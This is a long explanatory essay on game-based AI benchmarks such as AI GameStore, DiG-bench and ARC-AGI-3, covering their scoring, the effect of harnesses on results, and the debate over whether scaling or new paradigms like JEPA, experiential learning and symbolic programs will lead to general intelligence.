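In *AI GAMESTORE*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) proposed testing AI on all the games that people might design for each other. They argue that people use games to practise skills they need elsewhere, so the full range of human games should exercise nearly every human ability. They would weight each game by how likely people are to invent it and pass it on. Legg and Hutter's measure instead weights environments by simplicity, which gives most of the weight to games that nobody would enjoy.

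The researchers first selected 100 popular games from Apple's App Store and Steam, an online shop for computer games. They chose games that a person can play within a few minutes without specialist knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a simplified version of each game, and the researchers played each version and asked the model for corrections. This took about half an hour per game, so they can keep adding new ones.

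Each of 106 people played ten of the games for two minutes per game. Seven models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, played all 100 games for the same amount of game time. Because the models respond slowly, each game paused every second while the model chose its next actions. The model had a description of the game, recent screenshots and its own notes.

The best models scored less than 10% of the human average on most of the games. To combine the results, Ying and colleagues set the median human score on each game to 100, counted any model score below 1 as 1, and took the geometric mean across the 100 games. The best model's combined score was 8.5.

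Complete failures lower a geometric mean much more than an ordinary average. A model that scored 25 on two-thirds of the games and failed completely on the rest, with each failure counted as 1, would have a geometric mean of 25^(2/3), or about 8.5, but an ordinary average of about 17. Counting each failure as 0.1 would lower the geometric mean to about 4. The actual results were similar to this example, with the models making almost no progress on 30–40% of the games and usually reaching 10–30% of the human median on the others.

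Slow reactions explain little of the gap, because the models did about as badly on puzzles and turn-based games, where timing hardly matters. They had the most trouble with games that require memory, planning or working out how the game behaves. A bigger model didn't clearly help in this test, since the top six models did not differ significantly and must include at least one large model and a smaller related model from the same company.

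AI GameStore supports Togelius's claim about language models and unfamiliar games, at least for models released in 2025. It doesn't explain why they failed, since a model can have trouble seeing a game, understanding it or playing it. In 2011 Togelius, Tom Schaul and Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed measuring intelligence through games, and Togelius later helped build GVGAI, a framework for testing one program on many small video games. The argument for such tests is that famous game-playing programs succeeded at games their developers had prepared them for, which shows little about how they would do elsewhere.

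### DiG-bench with and without the rules

*DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) separated understanding a game from the other difficulties by using 70 text-only games written for the benchmark. A position is a short string of characters, and an action is a single character. The player doesn't know what the actions do or what counts as winning.

In one game, the player crosses a barrier by building a bridge. A later level has a barrier three times as wide, and the player has to discover that standing on a certain symbol while building triples the bridge's length. Many of the games have a creative mode, in which players can experiment without using up their limited steps.

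| Model | Games won out of 70 |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 27B, without the rules | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, without the rules | 18 |
| Claude Opus 5, without the rules | 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the rules | 69 |

The rules that Gemini received explained how each game worked and how to win but gave no advice on strategy, so Gemini had to plan and carry out the solution itself. It could do this in almost every game once it understood the rules, but it was weak at discovering them. Opus 5, released about five months after Gemini 3.1 Pro, won 50 games without being told the rules, so Gemini's weakness doesn't show that language models in general lack a mechanism for experimenting.

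Battleday and colleagues suggest that developers now train models on so many interactive environments that many short games resemble something from training. If so, the improvement is similar to what DeepMind saw with AdA, which adapted better to new tasks after training on a larger pool of tasks. The models would still be transferring what they learned, but perhaps only to games of broadly familiar kinds.

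For each of the 70 games, at least one person won on a first attempt. The players included keen puzzle solvers and people nominated by professors, and some spent over an hour on a game. The nearest equivalent for the models is to count every game that at least one of them beat, which gives 57 wins. On levels that both Gemini and people completed, Gemini averaged 46 steps and people averaged 49.

More reasoning also helps. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on the 21 public games from DiG-bench. The model won 11 at its medium reasoning setting, 16 at high and 19 at maximum. The games had been public since August, the month before Astra's release, so Astra probably had little opportunity to train on them.

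### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3 also withholds the rules, but its games are visual. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, describes 135 games. Of these, 25 are public, 55 are for testing commercial models and 55 are for a competition. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can use at most seven actions: five keys, an undo command and a click on any cell. Nothing moves until the player acts. The prompt tells a model only that it is playing a game and should try to win.

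Each game has several levels, and later ones add or combine mechanics. Zeng and colleagues describe some of the levels in LS20, a game where the player carries a symbol that has to match a target. On the second level, the player must rotate the symbol and discover that each refuelling station works only once. On the third, touching a certain object changes the symbol's colour. By the fifth, the object that rotates the symbol moves around, so the player has to time contact with it before running out of energy.

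The designers tried to rely only on knowledge that all people share, for instance that objects persist and that some pursue goals. They banned letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They also checked that the games differed. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers considered only games that at least two people completed. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore doesn't mean a typical person can solve them all. Successful attempts took a median of about eight minutes.

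### The scoring formula

A player's score on a level depends on how many actions they needed to finish it:

$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2$$

- $a_l$ is the number of actions the model used on level $l$.
- $h_l$ is the human baseline, roughly the median number of actions among the people who finished the level on their first try.
- $S_l$ is zero if the model doesn't finish the level.

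If the human baseline for a level is 10 actions, a model that finishes it in 20 scores (10/20)², or 25%. Without the square, it would score 50% for using twice as many actions as a person, which ARC Prize considered too generous. ARC Prize stops a run at five times the human number of actions, so the lowest score for a finished level is (10/50)², or 4%.

The levels of a game have weights of 1, 2, 3 and so on, so later levels count more. If the model completes the first $k$ of $n$ levels, its score for the game is

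$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

The first term is a cap, so a model cannot use very fast play on some levels to make up for levels it never finished. The final score is the average over all games.

A model can make a fair amount of progress in a game and still get a low score. In a game with five levels, the weights add up to 15. Suppose a model matches the human baseline on level 1, needs twice as many actions on levels 2 and 3, and fails on level 4. It gets (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25)/15, or 15%, although it finished three of the five levels.

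The formula captures only part of Chollet's definition of intelligence. It counts actions during the game but leaves out everything the model learned before. It also leaves out thinking time, so a model can reason at length between actions without losing points.

### From 0.5% to 62.7%

ARC Prize's main figures come from what it now calls its Standard harness, which gives every model the same simple interface.

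| Model | Tested in 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% |

The models scored so low in March that much simpler methods could compete with them. The winner of a 2025 trial competition used a small neural network that learned during play which actions would change the picture. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games. Three games are too few for a close comparison, but trying actions until something worked was evidently a better strategy than any the large models used at the time.

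On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave results for the model in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model keeps only what it writes in its notes. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's private reasoning between actions and condenses the earlier part of the conversation when it gets too long.

| Reasoning setting | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
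|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

In the Standard harness, more reasoning raised the score considerably. It also lowered the cost, because the model finished games in fewer actions. With the Provider Adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly mattered. Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning switched off, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

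This last result is puzzling if retained reasoning explains the difference between the harnesses, since a model with reasoning switched off should have little to retain. Condensing the earlier conversation instead of losing it may have mattered more.

### OpenAI's experiment in July

OpenAI had tested both features before Astra's release. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company's researchers wondered why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly on puzzle games when it had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. They found that ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from its past moves and short notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. One grid has 4,096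 cells, so even at one character per cell, the model could see no more than about 42 past screens.

When the researchers kept the reasoning and condensed old messages instead of dropping them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's records of human play that the average human tester would score 48%.

ARC Prize had good reasons to distrust harnesses. In its early tests, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a version of one public game without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper takes this as evidence that a harness built around a few known games may not help with others, and that a score achieved with a harness partly reflects the skill of the harness's designers.

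OpenAI's two settings, by contrast, contain no information about games. OpenAI uses them in its ordinary products, and they need no adjustment for a new game. A person whose thoughts vanished after every move would also play badly. The Provider Adapter result therefore seems fair for judging how much people have to supply for each task. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies' models, because each company could otherwise use a different memory system.

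The harness can't explain all of Astra's improvement. In the Standard harness, Astra's score was eight times Sol's. Even with retained reasoning and condensed messages, Sol had reached only 38.3%, and that was on the public games, which are easier than the ones ARC Prize used for Astra.

In its paper, ARC Prize rules out perception as the main obstacle because Opus 4.6 could solve a game almost perfectly with the right harness. Battleday and colleagues found evidence that perception was the main obstacle. When they rewrote five public ARC-AGI-3 games as text, Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level in about as many steps as people. In March it had scored 0.4% on the visual version of the test. But their harness also retained the model's reasoning, so the comparison changes both the format and the memory. Whichever change helped more, the March scores greatly understated how well the models could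 work out the rules of such games.

### Human parity and the claim of AGI

ARC Prize reported that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. That figure must refer to the Provider Adapter runs, because a model that did this could not score only 62.7%.

Astra's result is a strong answer to the complaint that game-playing AI needs far more practice than people do. MuZero needed the equivalent of weeks or years of play for each Atari game, while Astra learned unfamiliar games in fewer actions than people, with no practice games and no change to its weights. Astra's huge amount of prior training data still counts against it on Chollet's definition of intelligence, but the same training served all the games.

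In a statement OpenAI published at the launch, ARC Prize president Greg Kamradt described the result as effectively human parity on the benchmark. But ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI, and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that the evidence for such a claim was lacking. These positions are compatible because a system can match people on one test without being able to learn everything they can.

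Much of the public argument was about a misleading comparison. TNW notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. ARC Prize now plans to publish both results for each model.

OpenAI also changed five figures in its launch post after publication. Its draft for journalists gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, while the published version gave 99.99%. ARC Prize's table lists 98.6% for the maximum setting and 99.9% for the high setting, so OpenAI may have switched to the better run.

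### Did scaling close the gap?

In the spring, ARC Prize described its new test as a "qualitatively different challenge" from earlier ones. It argued that models reason well only in fields where they have extensive knowledge and where a program can check their answers during training. Within six months, a model's score on hidden games in the same harness had risen from almost zero to a high level. This is evidence against the view that this kind of system can't discover the rules of an unfamiliar game.

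It is less clear that scaling was responsible, because outsiders don't know how much of Astra's improvement came from a larger model and how much from new training methods or data. Developers could also have trained their models on imitations of the public games. ARC Prize suspects this happened with its earlier puzzles, intentionally or not. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 on those puzzles, the model used the correct colour for each number, although nothing in the prompt explained which number stood for which colour.

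ARC Prize made the hidden games in ARC-AGI-3 deliberately different from the public ones to prevent this. Astra's 19 wins on DiG-bench's public games are further evidence against a narrow trick, since those games look nothing like coloured grids. But both tests consist of short puzzles in which a player discovers a few rules and then applies them. Heavy training on such puzzles could produce a skill that works across many of them but doesn't extend much further.

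### What harnesses contribute

Harnesses have also produced some of the largest gains. TNW reports that Nvidia built one with which Claude Opus 5 cleared every level of ARC-AGI-3. Zeng and colleagues' harness, Schema, gives a detailed example of how this can work:

1. The model writes a program that predicts what each action will do.
2. The harness runs the program on every past move and reports any wrong predictions, which the model then corrects.
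3. A search inside the program looks for a sequence of actions that reaches a chosen goal.
4. The harness carries out the sequence in the real game, but stops as soon as something happens that the program did not predict.

Schema's approach is close to MuZero's method of planning with a learned world model. MuZero stored its model in a neural network after millions of frames, while Schema stores its model as readable code after a few dozen moves.

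On the 25 public games, Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7% in Claude Code, Anthropic's ordinary programming tool, and 99.2% in Schema. Zeng and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten longest games with parts of Schema removed.

| Version of Schema | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| Without checks against past moves | 62.3% |
| Without search | 59.2% |
| With notes in prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
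| Without stopping when a prediction fails | 52.4% |

The researchers ran these tests themselves on public games, so their knowledge of those games may have influenced Schema. But Schema also did well on two other benchmarks, so this is less of a concern than it is for the Duke harness.

The results with Schema could support either side. Fable 5 needed a world model, a search and a checking procedure that people had designed, and sceptics say language models lack such components. But Astra scored about as well on ARC-AGI-3 with nothing beyond a better memory. On DiG-bench, Schema raised Astra's wins from 11 to 19 at the medium reasoning setting but only from 19 to 21 at the maximum. A stronger model with more time to reason apparently does much of the harness's work itself. Other harnesses had not improved results on DiG-bench in Battleday and colleagues' tests.

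ARC Prize had predicted something similar. Its paper points out that step-by-step reasoning began as a technique outside the model and later became part of OpenAI's o1. The result of the first milestone prize in its 2026 competition, which covered entries up to 30 June, also fits this pattern. ARC Prize reports that the winning team, Tufa Labs, had a small open model write and run Python code while it played. The team found that hand-designed tools made the model perform worse, and attributed its progress to better base models and to letting the model use images as well as text.

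### Symbols inside a language model

ARC Prize noticed that Astra turned the games into compact symbolic world models. It wrote the mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the position and planning moves. Marcus can reasonably treat this as support for his view that deep learning needs symbolic reasoning. Schema supports that view more strongly, because it performed worse when prose replaced the program.

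Whether this points to a gap of kind or of degree depends on where the symbols come from. If people have to build a symbolic reasoner and attach it to the network, the gap was one of kind and they have started to close it. If a network trained on text, code and rewards starts writing its own rules, the existing method can learn symbolic reasoning. Astra's behaviour in the Standard harness looks more like the second case, because that harness has no built-in notation or search. Marcus would then be right that intelligence requires symbolic reasoning, and believers in scaling would be right that the existing method can produce it.

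However, the rules a model writes down don't necessarily control which moves it chooses. Changing the rules Astra has written during a game and checking whether its moves change would be good evidence, much as researchers altered the Othello network's internal board to see whether its predictions changed.

### Puzzles and the open world

ARC-AGI-3 leaves out much of what makes ordinary activities hard. Nothing in the game changes while the player thinks, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and there are at most seven kinds of action. Each level has a definite goal, and the player knows when they have reached it. A person starting a new job has none of these advantages. Other people keep acting while the newcomer thinks, mistakes can be permanent, and nobody tells the newcomer when a problem is solved.

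ARC Prize left fast reactions out of ARC-AGI-3 because it wanted to measure reasoning. That makes the test clearer but narrows what a perfect score can show. Battleday and colleagues likewise point out that discovering a game's rules is only one kind of discovery.

MazeBench, a step towards larger environments, is a 3D world of 256 connected rooms with 100 gems to collect. With Schema, Astra collected 33 gems in 36 hours, compared with a median of 29 among the 50 best human players on the leaderboard. It also reused a rule about sliding on ice about 25,000 actions after learning it. With Codex, OpenAI's ordinary programming tool, it had 23 gems after 20,673 actions, compared with 30 at the same point with Schema. Memory over long periods therefore still seems to depend partly on the harness.

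Astra also improved less and stood out less on broader tests than on ARC-AGI-3. TNW reports that on the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models on many kinds of task, Astra first scored 61, the same as its predecessor. It made up answers less often and did better at long office tasks, but did worse at scientific programming and at reasoning over long documents. Artificial Analysis soon revised the index, and *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3* (September 2026) reports that Astra tied for first with Claude Fable 5.1.

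The score on ARC-AGI-3 rose eightfold, but gains on other tasks were more modest. If ARC-AGI-3 measured the main thing that separated these models from general intelligence, most other tasks should have shown large gains too. This suggests that learning the rules of small, closed worlds was one weakness among several. AI GameStore would be a harder test for Astra in some ways, because its games move in real time and differ more from each other. The models in AI GameStore's February results were all older than those that later did well on ARC-AGI-3.

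## Proposals for a different approach and what they imply for forecasts

Researchers who think scaling today's methods won't produce general intelligence disagree about what is missing. Yann LeCun wants systems that predict states of the world instead of words. Rich Sutton and David Silver want systems that learn from their own experience instead of human text. Gary Marcus and François Chollet want to combine learning with symbolic programs.

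### LeCun and abstract prediction

LeCun left Meta, where he was chief AI scientist, in November 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs). Investors put in $1.03 billion and valued the company at $3.5 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). LeCun agrees that language models are becoming very good at writing code, as The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* reports, but he denies that this leads to human-level intelligence. In a lecture quoted by Fortune (2026), he called these models "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world."

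LeCun thinks a system needs a world model to plan with, and text leaves out much of what a small child knows about objects. Predicting raw video isn't a good substitute, because a model that has to predict every pixel wastes computation on unpredictable details, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. His alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts a summary of the scene that can omit those details.

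Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained such a system at Meta on more than a million hours of internet video. Training hides parts of a clip and reduces the following loss, counted over the hidden parts:

$$\lVert P(m, E(x)) - \bar{E}(y) \rVert_1$$

- $x$ is the clip with parts hidden, and $y$ is the whole clip.
- $E$ is the encoder, a network that turns a clip into lists of numbers summarising each part.
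- $P$ is the predictor, which fills in the summaries of the hidden parts. The marker $m$ tells it where they are.
- $\bar{E}$ is a copy of the encoder that supplies the correct answers.
- The bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences.

If the encoder summarised every clip as the same list of zeros, the predictor would always be right, but the system would have learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. V-JEPA 2 avoids it by updating the copy $\bar{E}$ slowly, as a running average of the encoder, and by never adjusting the copy to make prediction easier. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) describes another remedy, a penalty that directly discourages constant summaries.

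The team then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video from a robot arm, together with a record of how the arm moved. This predictor estimates how the summary of the scene will change after a given movement. Like MuZero, it plans without drawing the future, but it has no reward to maximise. The user shows it a picture of the desired result, and it proceeds as follows:

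1. It summarises the current camera image and the picture of the goal.
2. It samples 800 possible movements and predicts the summary that each would lead to.
3. It keeps the movements whose predicted summaries are closest to the goal and samples new ones around them. It repeats this ten times.
4. The arm makes the chosen movement, and the process starts again from a new camera image.

Choosing a movement takes 16 seconds. Cosmos, a video-generation model, needed four minutes on the same graphics card to consider a tenth as many movements. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a review of world models, calls this a fifteenfold speed advantage, but the advantage per movement considered is about 150-fold.

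Assran and colleagues tested the system in two labs that did not appear in its training data and ran each task ten times in each lab. They compared it with Octo, a model that imitates human demonstrations.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Move the arm to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
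| Pick up a cup and place it elsewhere | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it elsewhere | 10% | 65% |

This is real transfer to new rooms and objects, from very little robot data. The system still needed a lot of human help. People tried several camera positions by hand until one worked, and for the pick-and-place tasks they gave the system two intermediate pictures as well as the final one. Those pictures may explain why the system did better at picking up and placing an object than at grasping one, although with only 20 attempts per task, some of the difference could be chance.

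Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, removed the intermediate pictures. They trained predictors with between 22 million and 8 billion weights on data from 12 kinds of robot. On a real arm, the largest predictor grasped an object in 67% of attempts, lifted one in 50% and completed pick-and-place in 27%. A leading model that follows written instructions succeeded in 5%, 0% and 53% respectively, but the researchers warn that the comparison is loose because the models' training and the way their goals were specified differed.

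RoboJEPA's prediction error falls predictably with compute, much as the error of language models does, but the curve flattens early. The researchers fitted a formula to their smaller models, and it implies that going from 10^22 to 10^23 operations lowers the error on real-robot video only from about 0.23 to 0.22, and that no amount of compute would take it below 0.218. They conclude that their models are close to the best that the current data and training method allow.

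Two of their simulated tasks show why a stall in performance should be interpreted cautiously. When the arm had to reach around an obstacle, larger models often did no better than smaller ones until the team trained them on sharper images and to predict ten steps ahead instead of two. After that, performance rose steadily with compute. In the other task, no model could push an object towards a target until its training passed about 10^22 operations.

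So LeCun's approach works for simple manipulation, and it improves with scale too. The robot results don't test the separate claim that language models are a dead end. The small network that learned the Othello board from lists of moves is evidence that predicting tokens can also produce an internal representation of the world's state. LeCun can answer that a board is far simpler than a kitchen. Assran and colleagues also connected their video encoder to a language model, and the combination set records for its size at answering questions about video. JEPA therefore looks as much like a future component of language models as a replacement for them.

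Nobody has yet shown that abstract prediction from video leads to the skills language models already have, such as mathematics or programming. FutureSearch, a forecasting site, notes that recent papers from researchers linked to AMI don't beat leading models on recognised benchmarks. The News International found no release date for AMI's first world model.

### Sutton and Silver on learning from experience

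Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, has left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence. Its first funding round was reportedly about one billion dollars, according to a personal blog, *Era of Experience* (2026). Silver and Sutton set out the ideas behind the company in their essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They credit language models with a "sweeping level of generality", but argue that a system which imitates people can't go far beyond what people know. A model trained on the writings of 300 years ago would have explained the world in Newton's terms, and more of the same writings would not have led it to quantum mechanics, which required experiments.

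Silver and Sutton want agents that act over months or years, observe the consequences and keep learning from them. The reward would come from measurements of the world instead of a person's opinion of an answer. A health assistant, for example, might track a user's sleep and exercise and learn which advice lowers their resting heart rate. This extends the method that mastered board games to a world without a score. Silver and Sutton therefore accept the path that began with games but doubt human text as the foundation. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025) describes Sutton showing an audience a video of an infant exploring its toys, to illustrate a kind of learning that language models lack. In an interview with Patel that year, he argued that researchers who start from human knowledge tend to have trouble moving beyond it, as his "bitter lesson" would predict.

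The results in Go support him, since AlphaGo Zero became stronger by training without human games. But outside board games, the best results have come from systems that were first trained on text. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning achieved a great deal starting from a large language model but little starting from small ones. A model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from, as happened with MuZero in *Montezuma's Revenge*, and knowledge from text makes early successes much more likely. A system can learn Go without such knowledge because even random players finish their games and one of them wins.

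Experience of the real world also accumulates slowly. Suppose the health assistant has 10,000 users and gets one useful measurement from each per month. After a year it would have 120,000 rewards, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from about 5.3 million scored solutions. Silver and Sutton expect agents to learn models of the world and plan with them, which would let them learn more from each measurement. Their proposal therefore depends on something like LeCun's.

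### Marcus and Chollet on symbolic programs

Since the 1990s, Marcus has used the example of a small network trained to copy binary numbers but shown only even ones, which all end in 0. Given 0111, the number seven, a person infers the rule "repeat the input" and answers 0111. The network answers 0110, because its training never rewarded a 1 in the last place. A symbolic rule works for any input because it contains a variable, so Marcus wants systems that combine such rules with neural networks. AlphaZero's trouble with odd and even numbers in Nim seems to be a later case of the same problem.

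Chollet's proposal is program synthesis, which he pursues at Ndea, a company he co-founded. Given a few examples of a task, the system looks for a short program, such as "find the largest shape and colour it red", that reproduces all of them. If the program is right, it also works on new cases, and the system has learned the task from two or three examples. The search is difficult because even 50 possible instructions allow about 39 trillion eight-step programs. If a neural network could narrow each step to three plausible instructions, only 6,561 programs would remain. AlphaZero's network similarly helps its search by suggesting which moves to examine.

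The record of this approach on Chollet's puzzles is mixed. In *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026) compared 82 systems and found that program synthesis, hybrid systems and pure neural networks all scored two to three times lower on the second version of ARC than on the first. They infer that all the methods share a fundamental limitation, which would mean that adding symbols had not removed it. But their figures for the best commercial system, Gemini 3 Deep Think, weaken this conclusion, because its score dropped much less, from over 96% on the first version to 84.6% on the second.

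Marcus also cites changes of mind in the industry. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, he quotes the head of OpenAI betting that there is another architecture to find, as big an improvement as the transformer was. Marcus reads this as a retreat from scaling. But Altman could expect a better architecture and still believe that the present one can get there, and he has commercial reasons for sounding excited about research. Marcus adds that scaling has not led to AGI, but no other method has so far either, including his own.

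A better reply to both men is that people may not need to build in the symbols, because GPT-6 Astra wrote its own rules for unfamiliar games.

Researchers are also starting to combine these proposals. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) describes JEPA predictors with symbolic components, and *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* combines a JEPA world model with symbolic planning for long tasks.

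### Continual learning

Nearly all these critics say that AI needs continual learning. A language model's weights stay fixed while people use it, so it can repeat a mistake that a user corrected the day before.

Simply continuing the training doesn't work well, because the same weights store many things, and adjusting them for a new task can damage what they already store. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues had a model write its own training material about a passage and then train on it. The model then correctly answered 47.0% of questions about the passage without seeing the text, compared with 33.5% when it trained on the passage alone. But as it trained on more passages, its accuracy on earlier ones gradually fell.

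Developers have mostly worked around the problem. Models keep notes, search old conversations and condense long ones. These memory aids accounted for a large part of Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3. Good notes may be enough for many office jobs.

However, notes can only hold knowledge that can be put into words, a limit AI researchers have met before. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes how researchers in the 1970s interviewed doctors and turned their answers into hundreds of rules for diagnosing infections. The rules left out whatever the doctors knew but couldn't put into words. Similarly, a model that learns only through notes can record that a customer prefers short emails, but not the equivalent of a surgeon's touch or a chess player's eye for a position. Companies train each new model partly on what they learned from the last,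 so the knowledge may eventually reach the weights, but only after months and a lot of human work.

It is hard to say whether this counts against scaling. Larger models make better use of notes, so the practical gap may shrink even if no one solves the original problem. No published result yet shows a large model learning from ordinary use for months without forgetting.

### Learning from little data

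The other common complaint is that machines need too much experience. The article in Transformer compares a new driver in Florida, who needs 50 supervised hours, with Waymo's self-driving cars, which have covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. The road miles alone equal about 250 lifetimes of driving, at 13,000 miles a year for 60 years.

Like a person learning chess, a learner driver has a head start from evolution and some sixteen years of seeing and moving. JEPA can be seen as an attempt to give machines a similar start. V-JEPA 2 needed only 62 hours with a robot, but it was first trained on over a million hours of video. A sixteen-year-old has been awake for roughly 93,000 hours and can do far more than the robot, which moves objects such as cups. On this rough count, LeCun's method doesn't yet learn as efficiently as a person either.

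Very small networks provide better evidence that efficient learning is possible. Vahdati and colleagues report that CompressARC, with only 76,000 weights, solved 20–34% of the first ARC puzzles by training on each puzzle as it came. Another network, with 7 million weights, reached 45%. But neither can do anything except solve ARC puzzles. The winners of the 2025 ARC competition needed hundreds of thousands of artificial examples to score 24% on the second version of ARC.

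General models can now learn some new tasks quickly, as Astra did with the ARC-AGI-3 games, but only after enormous amounts of earlier training. That is a serious obstacle in robotics, because no collection of recorded movements is as large as the internet. Zholus and colleagues gathered 6,692 hours of recorded robot actions from 23 public datasets.

### When a change counts as a new paradigm

Under the rule used for the earlier cases, each of these proposals would be a new paradigm, but so are the language models of 2026 compared with GPT-3. The table compares them on the rule's three points.

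| | Learns from | How it learns | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Text | Predicting the next token | Transformer |
| Language models in 2026 | Text, images and their own checked attempts | Prediction, then reinforcement learning | Transformer, with tools and notes outside it |
| LeCun | Video and the effects of actions | Predicting summaries of the scene | Encoder and predictor, so far both transformers |
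| Sutton and Silver | The system's own experience | Reinforcement learning that doesn't stop | Left open |
| Marcus and Chollet | Examples, often very few | Learning combined with explicit rules or program search | Neural network with a symbolic part |

Tools and written memory don't count as a new paradigm under this rule, because they don't change the network or how it is trained. Yet they have removed weaknesses that critics once blamed on the architecture. For example, a language model that multiplies badly can now use a calculator.

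As with reasoning models, each side can interpret such additions in its own favour. A fairer test would require critics to name in advance a task and the additions that would count as conceding their point. LeCun comes closest, since he names the objective he considers mistaken. He would be wrong if a model trained mainly to predict tokens learned to do housework in unfamiliar homes, but he would have a strong case if the successful robots all predicted abstract states, even if a language model gave them instructions.

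### What researchers expect

In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics, in which 76% said that scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

That is a clear majority, but the question has the ambiguity just described. One respondent may have counted reasoning models and tools as current approaches, while another may have counted only bigger versions of GPT-4. The respondents also chose to take part, and the large companies that train the biggest models were not well represented. Most importantly for forecasting, the question wasn't about dates, so someone who answered "very unlikely" might expect the missing idea next year or a century from now.

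Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review published by RAND, call whether scaling will be enough "arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting". Language models drafted most of the text under human direction, and the review describes LeCun as Meta's chief AI scientist, though he had left months earlier. Its account of the disagreement is still useful. It reports that people who think scaling will be enough expect AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Those who think deep learning needs further ideas mostly say the 2030s or 2040s, and the more sceptical among them say the 2050s or later.

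The two groups are closer than the tone of their arguments suggests. LeCun himself wrote in 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", but warned that it could take much longer. Sarma and colleagues think the best evidence will come from training runs costing $10 billion or more, if the resulting models improve on tasks that are truly new to them. They also say that current systems may be unable to invent the architecture that replaces them. People would then have to make the breakthrough, which would lengthen the wait.

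### Alexander's estimate

The blogger Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that even someone who is sure a new paradigm is necessary shouldn't expect a long wait. He takes the transformer, introduced nine years ago in 2017, as the last advance of the required size. He then uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that things tend to last about as long again as they already have, to give even odds of another such advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three.

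The second number follows if we assume that today is a random moment in the wait between two advances. There is then a 25% chance that we are in the last quarter of the wait. In that case, the nine years behind us are at least three quarters of the total, so the total is at most twelve years and at most three remain. In general, if the last advance came *t* years ago, the chance of another within *s* years is

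$$\frac{s}{s+t}$$

The choice of the last comparable advance makes an enormous difference.

| Last comparable advance | Chance within 3 years | Chance within 9 years | Years until the chance reaches 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 60% | 82% | Under 1 |
| Transformer, 2017 | 25% | 50% | 3 |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16% | 36% | 5 |
| Multi-layer networks, 1967 | 5% | 13% | 20 |

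The dates are Alexander's. Someone who believes, like LeCun, that the field went wrong with language models should use the second or third row. Marcus, who thinks deep learning itself is only part of the answer, might choose the last row.

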